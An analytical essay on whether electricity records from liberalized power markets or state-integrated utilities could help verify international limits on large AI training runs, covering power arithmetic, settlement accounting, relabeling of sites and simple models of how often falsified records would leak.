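# Liberalized Electricity Markets and State-Integrated Utilities as Settings for Power-Based Verification of AI Training

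## What would a check on AI training need from electricity records?

Power-based verification uses evidence about electricity consumption to check whether artificial intelligence (AI) computing stays within agreed limits. Developers train the largest AI models by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in data centers, often for months, and a cluster of that size draws as much electricity as a town. If governments agreed to limit such training, power companies' records could help a verifier (the foreign government or international body that checks compliance) find out whether a country was keeping the agreement.

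In a liberalized market, separate companies generate, trade and sell electricity over a grid open to all of them, and several of these companies keep their own records of the same flow. In other countries, nearly all of the records are kept by a state-integrated utility, which is a state-controlled company that generates, transmits and sells electricity, or does most of these things. This difference suggests the hypothesis that records are much harder to falsify when many independent parties hold them than when one state monopoly does. Falsifying a record means making it show the wrong amount, place, customer or purpose of electricity use.

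The claim seems plausible because several organizations would have to keep a false story consistent. Whether it holds depends on what a verifier needs to learn from the records and who is hiding information. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that engineers are already building tools for a verified slowdown of AI development, so the question has some practical interest.

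### From chips to megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a facility draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount it uses over time. A facility that draws a steady 10 MW for one day uses 240 MWh.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip commonly used as a reference unit in this literature. The figure comes from the data sheet for Nvidia's server, so it excludes building cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of about 1 kW per chip. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

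The table below sets out the arithmetic for a run of 90 days, with examples of ordinary customers that draw a similar load.

| H100 chips | Steady power | Energy over 90 days | Other loads of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 216 MWh | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telecom equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2,160 MWh | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 12,960 MWh | About 5,500 American homes |
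| 10,000 | 10 MW | 21,600 MWh | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 280,800 MWh | The larger cryptocurrency mines |

A treaty that set its limit in megawatts would have to lower it often. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. On the first trend alone, the computation that took 130 MW would take about 32 MW three years later. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of about 4.8 in a single year.

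A violator can also divide the electricity load by spreading one training run over several data centers, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart consider a case in which 20 sites with 5,000 chips each replace one site with 100,000. Each site then draws about 6 MW. They suppose for illustration that the split adds 30 percent to the cost, which a government intent on violating an agreement could easily afford.

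The load a verifier would look for has a rough upper limit as well as a lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts each, those chips would draw 1,000 to 1,300 MW. That power could appear as one very large load, many small ones, or something in between.

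### What researchers have proposed

An early proposal appears in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which lists energy monitoring among the "national technical means", methods that one state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. The verifier could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. It would then estimate a data center's computation from the energy it received and compare the estimate with the agreed limit. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and that a state could evade the method by masking a data center's energy use or placing the data center inside a power plant.

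Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and taken the discrepancies as a sign that officials exaggerated growth. The comparison works only if the energy figures are more reliable than the growth figures. That was a reasonable assumption while officials had stronger reasons to inflate output than to adjust power statistics. An AI treaty that relied on electricity records would give a violator a direct reason to falsify them, so the Chinese precedent is less reassuring than it first appears.

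In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a narrower use for power data. If an agreement required each state to declare its data centers, information about the power system could help a verifier check the declaration for omissions, even if it revealed almost nothing about the computations. But a detailed map of a country's grid is also useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues discuss a secure computation that would combine the declaring state's grid data with the verifier's own estimates without exposing either. They caution that a verifier could design its inputs to extract military secrets, and that the declaring state could learn from the exchange how good the verifier's intelligence is.

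Power data have two further uses at sites that a verifier already knows about. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting", in which the verifier compares the power a site draws with what its declared chips should need. A higher draw than expected suggests undeclared chips. The comparison is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers. Power data are more decisive when a state promises to switch a data center off, because chips cannot train a model without power, though the verifier would still have to know about backup generators.

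Koopmanschap and Barten give the most specific account of the limits, asking at what size a hidden facility stops being detectable. AI computing typically produces a high load that varies little between day and night. Most commercial buildings do not have this pattern, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW per site, with some as large as 500 MW. A utility can see a 10 MW load, but the load blends in with those of these other customers. Even a cluster of 100,000 chips would not stand out by its size alone.

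They point out two other weaknesses. The method needs the cooperation of the utility, which a cheating state may not allow, and it can't detect a facility that generates its own power off the grid. They still see value in power data as a complement to satellite images. A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill. In the test they cite, a program for recognizing data centers from above found every site larger than 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones.

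### Existence, ownership and use

An electricity record can help a verifier establish that a load exists, whose it is, and what it does. Each of these requires different information.

National totals are of almost no help in establishing that a load exists. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. (One terawatt-hour is a million MWh.) In a country of that scale, a site that draws 130 MW all year uses about 1.1 terawatt-hours, or 0.03 percent of the total. If a hot summer or a weak year for heavy industry moves the total by 1 percent, the change is about 35 times as large as the site's use. Even a hidden cluster of a million chips, which would be a very serious violation, would account for only about 0.3 percent, so the country could report its total accurately without revealing the cluster.

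Local records are much more informative. Suppose a substation, where the grid changes voltage to supply an area or a large customer, delivers 300 MW. A 130 MW site would make up more than 40 percent of that load, and an engineer who compared the power delivered with the known customers' use would notice the gap at once. A 6 MW site would make up only 2 percent, which could pass for ordinary growth. Finding it would require records of each customer's power use over time.

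With such records, the check that Harack and colleagues have in mind could work roughly as follows. The verifier would list every customer with a large, steady load, then remove the declared data centers and the smelters and other plants that satellite images or visits could confirm. The remaining customers would be candidates for inspection. This procedure is an inference from the proposals above, and its drawback is that a government would have to show a foreign body how much electricity the country's largest industrial customers use.

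Ownership is a separate matter because records can be falsified by relabeling, which leaves the amount of electricity correct but misstates the customer or purpose. A government could hide a 100 MW training site by leaving every reading unchanged and recording the customer as a cryptocurrency mine or a metals plant. The label would be believable because these sites also draw steady loads, a resemblance that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a problem of detection. This matters for the claim about independent record-holders because a company that measures the flow correctly may have no way of knowing whether the label is true.

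Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the amount of hidden computation, because the operator controls much of what determines how much energy each operation uses. Power readings are more promising for identifying the type of computation, provided the meter is fast enough. Large training runs alternate between intense calculation and exchanging results among chips, in a cycle that repeats about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it.

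Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center with a trusted meter at its power input and built a detector that follows the training cycle as its pace drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needed at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise they tested, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the computation required by 93 to 267 percent. The study included no measurements from a real data center, and an energy store large enough to smooth the load completely would defeat the method.

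A utility's records are unlikely to preserve this signal, because a meter that stores one reading every 15 minutes averages over about 900 training cycles and leaves a flat line. This implies that a verifier who wants to know what a site does must first find it and then install its own meter there. Ordinary electricity records can help locate the site, but their only information about its use is whatever description the customer or an official has entered.

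### State cheating and private cheating

The check could be meant to catch state cheating or private cheating. In state cheating, the government itself hides a facility or falsifies the record. In private cheating, a company or local official hides a facility from a national government that wants to comply. Both put the country in breach, but the government is the verifier's adversary in the first case and a potential ally in the second.

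Scher and Thiergart concentrate on well-resourced states, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They acknowledge that a focus on data centers may be enough in less adversarial situations, such as when a government regulates its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country's controls work, and leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforces the rules at home.

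*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument closest to the claim about independent record-holders. Some of the methods it proposes, such as whistleblower programs and staff interviews, rely on large groups finding it hard to collude without a leak. It adds that financial documents would be harder to forge where insiders can report the forgery. By extension, a false electricity record should be harder to sustain when people at a generator, a grid company and a retailer must all stay silent.

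Baker and colleagues also give the main reasons for doubt. A violator may confine the secret to a few well-vetted people under surveillance. A government may also coordinate chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier, in which case their formal separation offers little protection. Power companies could be in the same position under a common order, a binding instruction that makes formally separate record-holders act as one. Protection against state cheating therefore depends on how many companies could refuse to take part or would reveal the cheating, rather than on how many companies there are.

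State-integrated utilities may, however, make private cheating easier to detect. A government that wants to comply can order its utility to search a single set of customer accounts for large, steady loads. In a liberalized market, it may first have to collect records from many companies, in different formats and under different confidentiality rules. But if a local manager at a state-integrated utility takes a bribe to relabel a customer, there may be no outside record that contradicts the entry.

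A verifier that finds a hidden training site will not always know whether the government or a company hid it. A government that hid the site would have good reason to blame a company and present itself as another victim. The verifier would then want to know what the government's own records had shown about the site, but would have trouble trusting those records if the only copy came from a utility that the government controls.

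## Who records the electricity a data center uses?

Several organizations record the electricity that a large data center uses, because each has to charge or pay someone for it. The structure of a country's power industry determines how many of these organizations are independent of the government. A 300 MW data center that runs at 90 percent of capacity on average would draw 270 MW, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips, not counting the power used for cooling. It would use about 2.365 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, worth about $118 million at a wholesale price of $50 per MWh.

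### The chain of records in a liberalized market

The table below lists records of the site's electricity, from the first connection request to the fuel that power plants burn. Here a grid company owns the lines, and a retailer buys power wholesale and sells it to customers. Details differ between markets, and one company may hold several of these records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Who relies on it for money | Customer's name? |
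|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection study | Grid company, often also the system operator | Location, maximum load, equipment, opening date | Grid company, which has to pay for new lines | Yes, or the developer's |
| Grid contract | Grid company and customer | Reserved capacity and charges | Grid company, and other customers who share the cost of the grid | Yes |
| Revenue meter | Grid company or a meter-reading firm | Energy used, often every 15 or 30 minutes | Grid company, retailer and customer | Usually an account number |
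| Retailer's accounts | Retailer | The customer's bills, and wholesale purchases for all customers together | Retailer and the firms that sell to it | On the bills only |
| Generators' sales | Power plant owners | Output and price | Owners and their lenders | Only under a direct contract |
| Dispatch | System operator | Output of each plant and flows on the grid | Generators that the operator pays to adjust output | Rarely |
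| Settlement | System operator or a settlement company | Energy and payments for each market participant | All market participants | Usually only the retailer's |
| Regulatory filings | Regulator or statistics agency | Annual sales by class of customer | Utilities whose prices the regulator sets | Rarely |
| Fuel and emissions reports | Plant owners, fuel suppliers, environmental agency | Fuel burned and gases emitted | Fuel suppliers, and plants that must buy emission permits | No |

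The connection study is the earliest record and often the most detailed. A 300 MW load may need its own substation, so the grid company's engineers have to know where the site is and how its equipment will behave when the voltage dips. But the study describes a plan, and many planned data centers never open. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the system operator for most of Texas, has to allow for this in its forecasts. The main scenarios in ERCOT's *2025 RTP Economic Analysis Update* (2025) include large loads with either a signed connection agreement or an "officer letter", while a second set includes only those with signed agreements.

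Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that special tariffs for large loads are taking shape, partly to weed out speculative projects. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the US Department of Energy has argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service, shrinks or falls through. The department is concerned with who should pay for new power plants, but a verifier could use the same tracking to look for sites that obtained a connection and never appeared as customers.

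Once the site opens, meter readings become the most important record. Under ERCOT's *Section 11* (2024), the part of its rulebook on meter data, ERCOT reads some meters remotely, including those at power plants. Grid companies read the others and send ERCOT the results. ERCOT checks the readings it collects for gaps and implausible jumps, and compares them with backup meters where there are any. It also sends daily updates on each site's account to the retailer, the meter reader and the grid company, any of which can dispute an entry.

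A site stays in ERCOT's records even when its readings are missing. If no data arrive for a large customer, ERCOT estimates the site's use from its own use on the most recent matching day of the week, going back as far as 12 months. It also sends the grid company a list of accounts that have had no data for 38 days. Hiding an established data center would therefore require a false reading or a closed account. A new one would be easier to hide, because someone could connect it without opening an account.

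The system operator has a second set of measurements. It needs to know the flows on the grid at every moment to balance supply and demand, so it collects readings from instruments at plants and substations as well as from billing meters. These readings could contradict a false bill. They would not show what the electricity was used for, because the operator doesn't need to know that to balance the grid.

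Fuel and emissions reports are less direct evidence of a data center's electricity use. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, so supplying the site entirely from gas would add nearly 950,000 tons a year. A verifier could detect unreported generation by comparing a plant's fuel purchases with its reported output. But the grid mixes power from many plants, so fuel records cannot show which customer used the extra output.

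### Who pays when energy goes missing?

Settlement is the accounting that turns meter readings into what each market participant owes or is owed. It has to deal with the fact that measured supply and measured use never match exactly. Some energy turns into heat in the lines, some meters are wrong, and some customers steal. ERCOT estimates the losses in the lines and calculates what remains for every 15-minute interval:

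unaccounted-for energy = generation − (metered use + estimated losses)

Suppose plants supply 14,000 MWh in one interval, close to the Texas average, and metered use plus estimated losses come to 13,980 MWh. This leaves 20 MWh unaccounted for. The metered use includes 67.5 MWh at the example site. If that reading disappears while the site keeps drawing power, the unaccounted-for energy rises to 87.5 MWh.

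The generators expect payment for the energy they delivered, so ERCOT charges the retailers and utilities that serve everyone else for it. Its formula puts more of the charge on small customers than on large ones. The table below applies ERCOT's weights to the site's missing energy. The loads are invented round numbers that total roughly the load of the Texas system.

| Customers | Assumed average load | ERCOT's weight | Extra cost per year |
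|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose use over the day ERCOT estimates from a standard profile | 20,000 MW | 1.00 | $76.3 million |
| Customers on local networks with interval meters | 20,000 MW | 0.50 | $38.2 million |
| Customers connected directly to the high-voltage grid | 10,000 MW | 0.10 | $3.8 million |
| City utilities and cooperatives that have not joined the retail market, metered at high voltage | 5,000 MW | 0 | $0 |

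A retailer with a tenth of the customers in the first row would pay about $7.6 million a year for electricity its customers never used, adding about 0.9 percent to a wholesale bill of $876 million. Electricity retailers have thin margins, so the company would have good reason to complain if it knew the cause.

A hidden load would raise the retailer's charge for unaccounted-for energy (UFE), but nothing would connect the charge to a particular site. ERCOT's public *UFE Analysis Reports* give the yearly volume and cost, along with any factors that may have contributed. A hidden load of 270 MW would add to UFE day and night, all year, which random meter errors would not do. An analyst could infer that something was wrong, but would still have to find the site.

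The search is easier where settlement covers a smaller area. According to National Grid's *Supplier Load Estimation*, New England's rules require retail use to match wholesale supply in each zone, and the utility divides any difference among suppliers by zone and hour. In a zone with an average load of 3,000 MW, the example site's missing energy would be 9 percent of the total. In Alberta, Canada, grid companies must file a report when unaccounted-for energy moves outside set limits. ENMAX's *UFE Reasonableness Exception Report* lists possible theft among the causes, along with faulty meters and errors in estimating losses.

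Britain has had cases of both detection and delay. Elexon, which administers settlement there, compares regional totals over time, a check that can work without anyone suspecting a particular meter. Elexon's *Investigations into potential Settlement errors in two GSP Groups* reports that this monitoring pointed to errors in London and southeastern England. Its *Update on investigations into Settlement errors at two GSP groups* reports that on-site inspectors found a meter in each region connected in reverse, which had been recording incoming energy as outgoing.

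Errors in electricity settlement can continue for more than a year, even when they cost competitors money. Utility Week's *Octopus settlement error costs other suppliers £50m* describes how, from June 2022 until October 2023, the retailer Octopus Energy estimated the power that about 40,000 customers with small generators sent to the grid, although actual readings were available. The estimates were far too high. Britain's settlement system applies a correction factor in each region so that the energy charged to suppliers matches the energy that entered the network, and the inflated exports pushed this factor up. Other suppliers paid at least £49 million too much, which they were due to recover.

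A hidden load is also harder to notice when the records already contain large discrepancies. Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, says that the gap between energy entering local networks and energy allocated to suppliers has grown. It proposed raising the cap on household energy prices to reflect this. The change would be fair to suppliers, but it would also give them less reason to look for the missing energy, since their customers would cover more of the cost.

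A government could try to keep the other retailers from paying by also falsifying the supply figures. If a power plant reported 2,365 GWh less than it produced, the totals would balance. But the plant's owner would need $118 million a year from another source, and its fuel records would no longer match its reported output. Two companies would have to keep the secret, and one of them would have to justify the payment to its accountants.

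On-site generation avoids most of these difficulties. ERCOT's rules let some sites subtract their own generation from their use before settlement, and RTO Insider notes that this can reduce the volume of energy settled, although the conditions are strict. If the example data center drew its 270 MW from a 1,000 MW plant behind the same meter, settlement would show a plant producing 730 MW, and the missing 270 MW would not appear in any other retailer's bill. Wasil and colleagues warned that a state could place a data center inside a power plant.

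### How large is the site compared with a grid?

Customers on ERCOT's grid used more than 488 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (ERCOT, 2026), and the example site would account for about 0.5 percent of that. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, of which the site would be about 0.02 percent.

Normal grid losses are large enough to hide the site's electricity use in the records. To allow for losses on its local network, National Grid counts 103.8 MWh of supply for every 100 MWh it delivers to Massachusetts customers at higher voltage, and 106.9 MWh at lower voltage. If a grid of ERCOT's size lost 5 percent overall, it would lose about 24,000 GWh, or ten times the site's annual use. A utility that controlled the whole record could then hide the site's use by reporting losses of 5.5 percent. In China, reporting 5.02 percent instead of 5.00 percent would be enough.

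The gap would still be obvious at the local substation, so whoever falsified the national figure would also have to withhold the local figures or spread the false losses over many lines.

### The same site under a state-integrated utility

A state-integrated utility does most of the same physical work, but nearly all the records stay inside one organization. Its planners study the connection, its customer department signs the contract and reads the meter, and its control center decides which of its own plants will run. No separate retailer buys power from the plants, so there is no market settlement. The utility's accountants compare output with sales and treat the difference as losses. A regulator or ministry relies on the totals the utility chooses to report, unless it has the staff and authority to check them.

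If the site's 2,365 GWh were left out of the sales accounts, the utility would pay for fuel and equipment with no matching revenue. At the same price of $50 per MWh, the shortfall would again be about $118 million. But the state owns the utility, so it could accept the lower profit or pay for the electricity through another budget. No outside company would be billed for energy that its customers had not used. The government would mostly be moving its own money, whereas in a liberalized market it would have to compensate those who lost money or persuade them to stay quiet.

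A finance ministry may still ask why profits fell, and a manager whose pay depends on reducing losses may not want to report an increase. Foreign lenders may have a right to see audited accounts. Outsiders may also hold records such as invoices for imported fuel or readings from a power line that crosses the border. These records limit how far the utility can misstate its total output, but would rarely contain enough detail to expose one customer.

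The utility's engineers would also need to know the real load to keep the grid stable, so the control room would probably have an accurate record even if the published accounts were false. A verifier would then learn more from control-room data, or from a staff member willing to talk, than from another official report based on the same accounts.

A centrally controlled utility does not necessarily know what its customers do. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) argue in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that China's large grid companies are well placed to register data centers in a standard way, but that the country has put few such systems into practice. The grid companies often become involved only when a project needs a grid connection, and they rely on the developer's declared power demand. A company could exploit this to deceive the government, though a government that wanted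 to hide something would not need to.

### The single buyer

Many countries have a system between a liberalized market and a state-integrated utility. In these countries, a state company called a single buyer buys all wholesale power from plants, some of them privately owned, and resells it to local distributors or directly to customers. Private plants typically sell to it under long-term contracts. Their owners have a meter reading and an invoice for each sale, and the owners' lenders and fuel suppliers have their own records.

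If private plants produced all of the example site's electricity, they would invoice the single buyer for about $118 million a year. The single buyer couldn't erase these purchases without leaving a private company unpaid. On the supply side, it would face the same obstacle as a government trying to falsify generators' records in a liberalized market.

But a private plant earns the same amount whether its power goes to a hospital or to a secret data center. The single buyer could pay every invoice in full and then record the data center's energy as losses or as sales to other customers. Generators would have no reason to complain, and in many cases they would be unable to tell. If the single buyer sells to separate distribution companies, it must also avoid charging them for the missing energy, because they would object just as retailers do. If it sells to customers itself, the state controls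 everything that happens after the purchase.

The government could also hide electricity use by underreporting the output of state-owned plants. Suppose private plants generate 60 terawatt-hours a year and state plants generate 40. The private companies' records can confirm the 60, but the government could report only 37.6 for its own plants and use the other 2.4 for the hidden site without changing any private invoices. The protection a single-buyer system gives therefore depends on how much of the power comes from private plants and on who keeps the records after the single buyer has bought it.

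### Hiding the energy and relabeling it

Removing energy from the records is difficult in a liberalized market because the totals no longer match and someone loses money. Relabeling the site avoids both problems. If a government calls the 300 MW site a metals plant, the meter readings, wholesale purchases, generation, dispatch, settlement and fuel reports can all remain accurate. The site pays its bill of $118 million, and no retailer has to cover a shortfall.

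A false description of a data center has to appear in the connection application, the grid contract and the retailer's customer file, and perhaps in a form for the statistics agency. None of these entries affects the energy balance. In settlement, for example, ERCOT shares out unaccounted-for energy using weights that depend on the customer's voltage and type of metering, so replacing "data center" with "metals plant" at the same connection would change no one's charge.

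Relabeling a data center is easiest in the first application for power. If a front company applies as a metals manufacturer, the grid company may copy that description into its contract and pass it on to the retailer and the regulator. All three records would then agree, and each organization could have acted in good faith. A verifier still couldn't treat that agreement as evidence of the site's real purpose, however many organizations held records, because every record would repeat the applicant's own description.

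A label becomes harder to falsify when someone's income depends on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes how US regulators are creating new customer classes so that data centers, not households, pay for the grid investments they cause. If only data centers paid the higher rate, a false label would shift costs to other customers, who could demand an investigation. But the new classes may also cover other large customers with similar demand, such as metals plants. A data center labeled as a metals plant would then pay the same rate, so the label would again have no financial effect.

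Grid engineers may have their own reasons to identify data centers. Large data centers can disconnect almost at once when the voltage dips, and a sudden loss of several hundred megawatts can disturb a whole region. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 商傳媒, says that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. Such standards would give a system operator a reason to learn which large customers are data centers. The operator might also notice if a supposed metals plant reacted to a disturbance as a data center would.

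### Why do official statistics rarely show data centers?

Relabeling would often require no false entry in national statistics, because most countries have no separate category for data centers. Utilities group customers by tariff, typically into homes, businesses and industry, and statistics agencies build on those groups. Wang and colleagues note that official energy statistics often place data centers under commercial use or information and communication technology as a whole. Some data centers occupy part of an office building and share its meter, so the utility has no separate reading to report.

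Creating the category afterward took considerable work in Ireland. The Irish statistics office, the CSO, says there is no agreed definition of a data center. It searched for the names and aliases of known operators, examined customers in particular business parks, and checked every meter with annual use above one GWh. It then picked out the high-use meters that had no link to high employment or to another heavy user of power, such as a cement factory. A verifier might carry out a similar search, which relies on information from outside the power system. The employment check could also expose some relabeling, since a real metals plant with a 300 MW load would need workers and deliveries of raw material.

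Surveying operators has not worked well so far. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) piloted a survey of 50 facilities and received 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 it began a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency mines under an emergency procedure. A trade association and a mining company sued, partly because the survey would disclose proprietary information, and a federal court in Texas temporarily halted it. EIA then agreed to end the survey and destroy the data it had collected.

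Researchers have had to use models instead. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of computing equipment and estimates how much power each device and its cooling will need. Such estimates can differ widely. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of worldwide data center electricity use in 2020 ranging from 196 to 1,200 terawatt-hours.

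The United States is now trying again to collect direct figures. In March, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys and had identified 196 companies for them. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator called the pilots a step toward a mandatory national survey and said they also cover on-site generation, which a utility's records may miss. In November, the agency proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and would publish only combined results. The notice does not specify whether answering would be mandatory.

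This survey would probably do little to reveal a hidden site, because its operator would not respond or would give false answers. Information from utilities would be a better check. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 that would add computing sites to an EIA form that utilities already file every year. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. A utility could list the example site on that register based on its size alone, even if the customer had lied about its purpose.

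## How much harder do independent record-holders make falsification?

A government that wanted to erase a 270 MW data center from the records would have to deal with several record-holders (organizations that keep their own records of the power flow) in a liberalized market, but only one under a state-integrated utility. How much this difference helps a verifier depends on how likely each organization is to expose the falsification and whether the organizations would act independently.

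### Why another record-holder helps

Every additional record-holder brings in people whom the government has to persuade or deceive. Someone may refuse to enter a false figure, or may agree and later tell a journalist. People also make mistakes, and a market that settles every 15 minutes has 35,040 intervals a year in which the false load has to match across every company's records. A company that changes its billing software, or hires an analyst who doesn't know about the arrangement, could expose a mismatch by accident.

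Some holders, such as the retailers that would be charged for the missing energy, would also lose money. Their complaints could start an inquiry the government did not want.

Research on taxation offers some theoretical support. *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) models why governments can rely on firms to report what they pay their employees. In the model, firms and employees cannot keep colluding to misreport pay when the firm has many employees and accurate business records, because any one employee may reveal it. Electricity markets are similar in that many people work with the records and the companies need accurate ones to get paid.

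The comparison fits private cheating better than state cheating. A government has good reason to listen to an employee who reports tax evasion, because the report helps it, but it may imprison one who reports a secret government data center.

### A simple model

A simple model gives a sense of how much extra holders could matter. It is an original illustration and does not come from the verification literature, and its inputs are not measurements. Suppose a violator has to falsify records at n organizations. Let q be the probability that any one of them exposes the falsification, by refusal, leak, mistake or complaint, during the period in which the violator needs secrecy. If the organizations act independently, the probability that the falsification survives is

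survival = (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.2, this is 0.80 for one holder and about 0.17 for eight. The eight might be a grid company, the system operator, a settlement company, the site's retailer and four competing retailers.

In practice, q would differ between holders, so one organization with a strong reason to object can be more useful to a verifier than several with little reason to. A single competitor that was losing money and had a 0.6 chance of exposing the falsification would leave a survival probability of 0.40. Eight holders with nothing at stake and a 0.1 chance each would leave 0.43.

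The government may also be able to bind all the holders with a common order. Let c be the probability that it does so and that they then act as one. The formula becomes

survival = c(1 − q) + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

The part before the plus sign covers cases in which the order works, and the rest covers cases in which each organization decides for itself. The table gives the results for q = 0.2.

| Number of holders | No common order (c = 0) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
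|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

When c is 0.5, a falsification has about a 0.48 chance of surviving with eight holders, and adding more holders never lowers that chance below 0.40. Four holders that the government cannot give orders to provide almost the same protection (a 0.41 chance of survival) as an unlimited number that it has an even chance of controlling.

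Reducing c is therefore often more useful than adding companies. With eight holders, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces survival to 0.42, about the same effect as adding six more holders. A verifier assessing a country's records would learn more from the government's legal powers over power companies than from the number of companies.

Treating the holders under a common order as a single holder is a simplification. An order to eight companies has to reach people in all eight, any of whom might leak it, so the government's risk of exposure could be higher. But criminal penalties could make everyone less willing to talk. If the order reduced the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of the falsification surviving with eight holders and c = 0.5 would rise from 0.48 to 0.56.

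### How often do people leak?

The value of 0.2 for q is only an assumption, but there has been one well-known attempt to estimate how often people reveal secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden, using the formula

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability of exposure within t years, N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's probability of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one person reveals it in a given year. This version assumes that the group stays the same size, which suits a falsification that needs constant upkeep. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) gives a general version for groups that grow or shrink.

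Grimes estimated p, the leak rate per person per year, from three scandals: PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated the leak rate from that. The estimates run from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI. At the PRISM rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure.

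These rates imply a low chance of exposure when few people need to know the secret. Suppose 25 people at each power company know about a hidden data center, and the government needs to keep it secret for five years. At the PRISM rate, the chance of exposure is 0.05 percent with one company and 0.4 percent with eight. At the FBI rate, it is 3 percent with one company and 21 percent with eight.

On these figures, leaks alone would put q at 0.03 or less, well below the model's 0.2. For q to reach 0.2, about 190 people at each company would have to know if they leaked at the FBI rate, or about 11,000 if they leaked at the PRISM rate. So the argument for independent holders would have to rely mainly on refusals, mistakes and complaints about money, which the formula mostly leaves out.

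Grimes's formula also does not account for where people work, so it gives 200 people at one state utility the same chance of leaking as 25 people at each of eight companies. Separate companies raise the chance of a leak only if they force the government to tell more people or if their employees are more willing to talk, and both seem likely. A state utility might confine the secret to a few people in its control room and accounts department, while separate companies would each have to tell a few people of their own.

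The leak rates are open to serious objections. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody can count the ones that remain secret, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledges this possibility but argues that other choices in the study, such as counting all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, bias the estimate downward.

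Hagen objects to that choice too, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. In the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 people, although only 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. With 28 people, the same calculation gives a leak rate of about 0.0044, 18 times the rate with 500. A group of 25 would then have a 40 percent chance of exposure in five years. Depending on the case and the head count, q for one company could be anything from almost zero to 0.4, so this evidence neither supports nor rules out 0.2.

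Another objection, which Hagen takes from M Dentith, favors independent record-holders. The people who exposed the three scandals worked in or near the institutions but were not conspirators, and they came across wrongdoing that others had planned. This suggests that a verifier should consider how many honest people could notice something wrong, as well as how many people are in on the secret. More people could notice if several companies held their own data, though Hagen doubts that anyone could measure how many such people there are.

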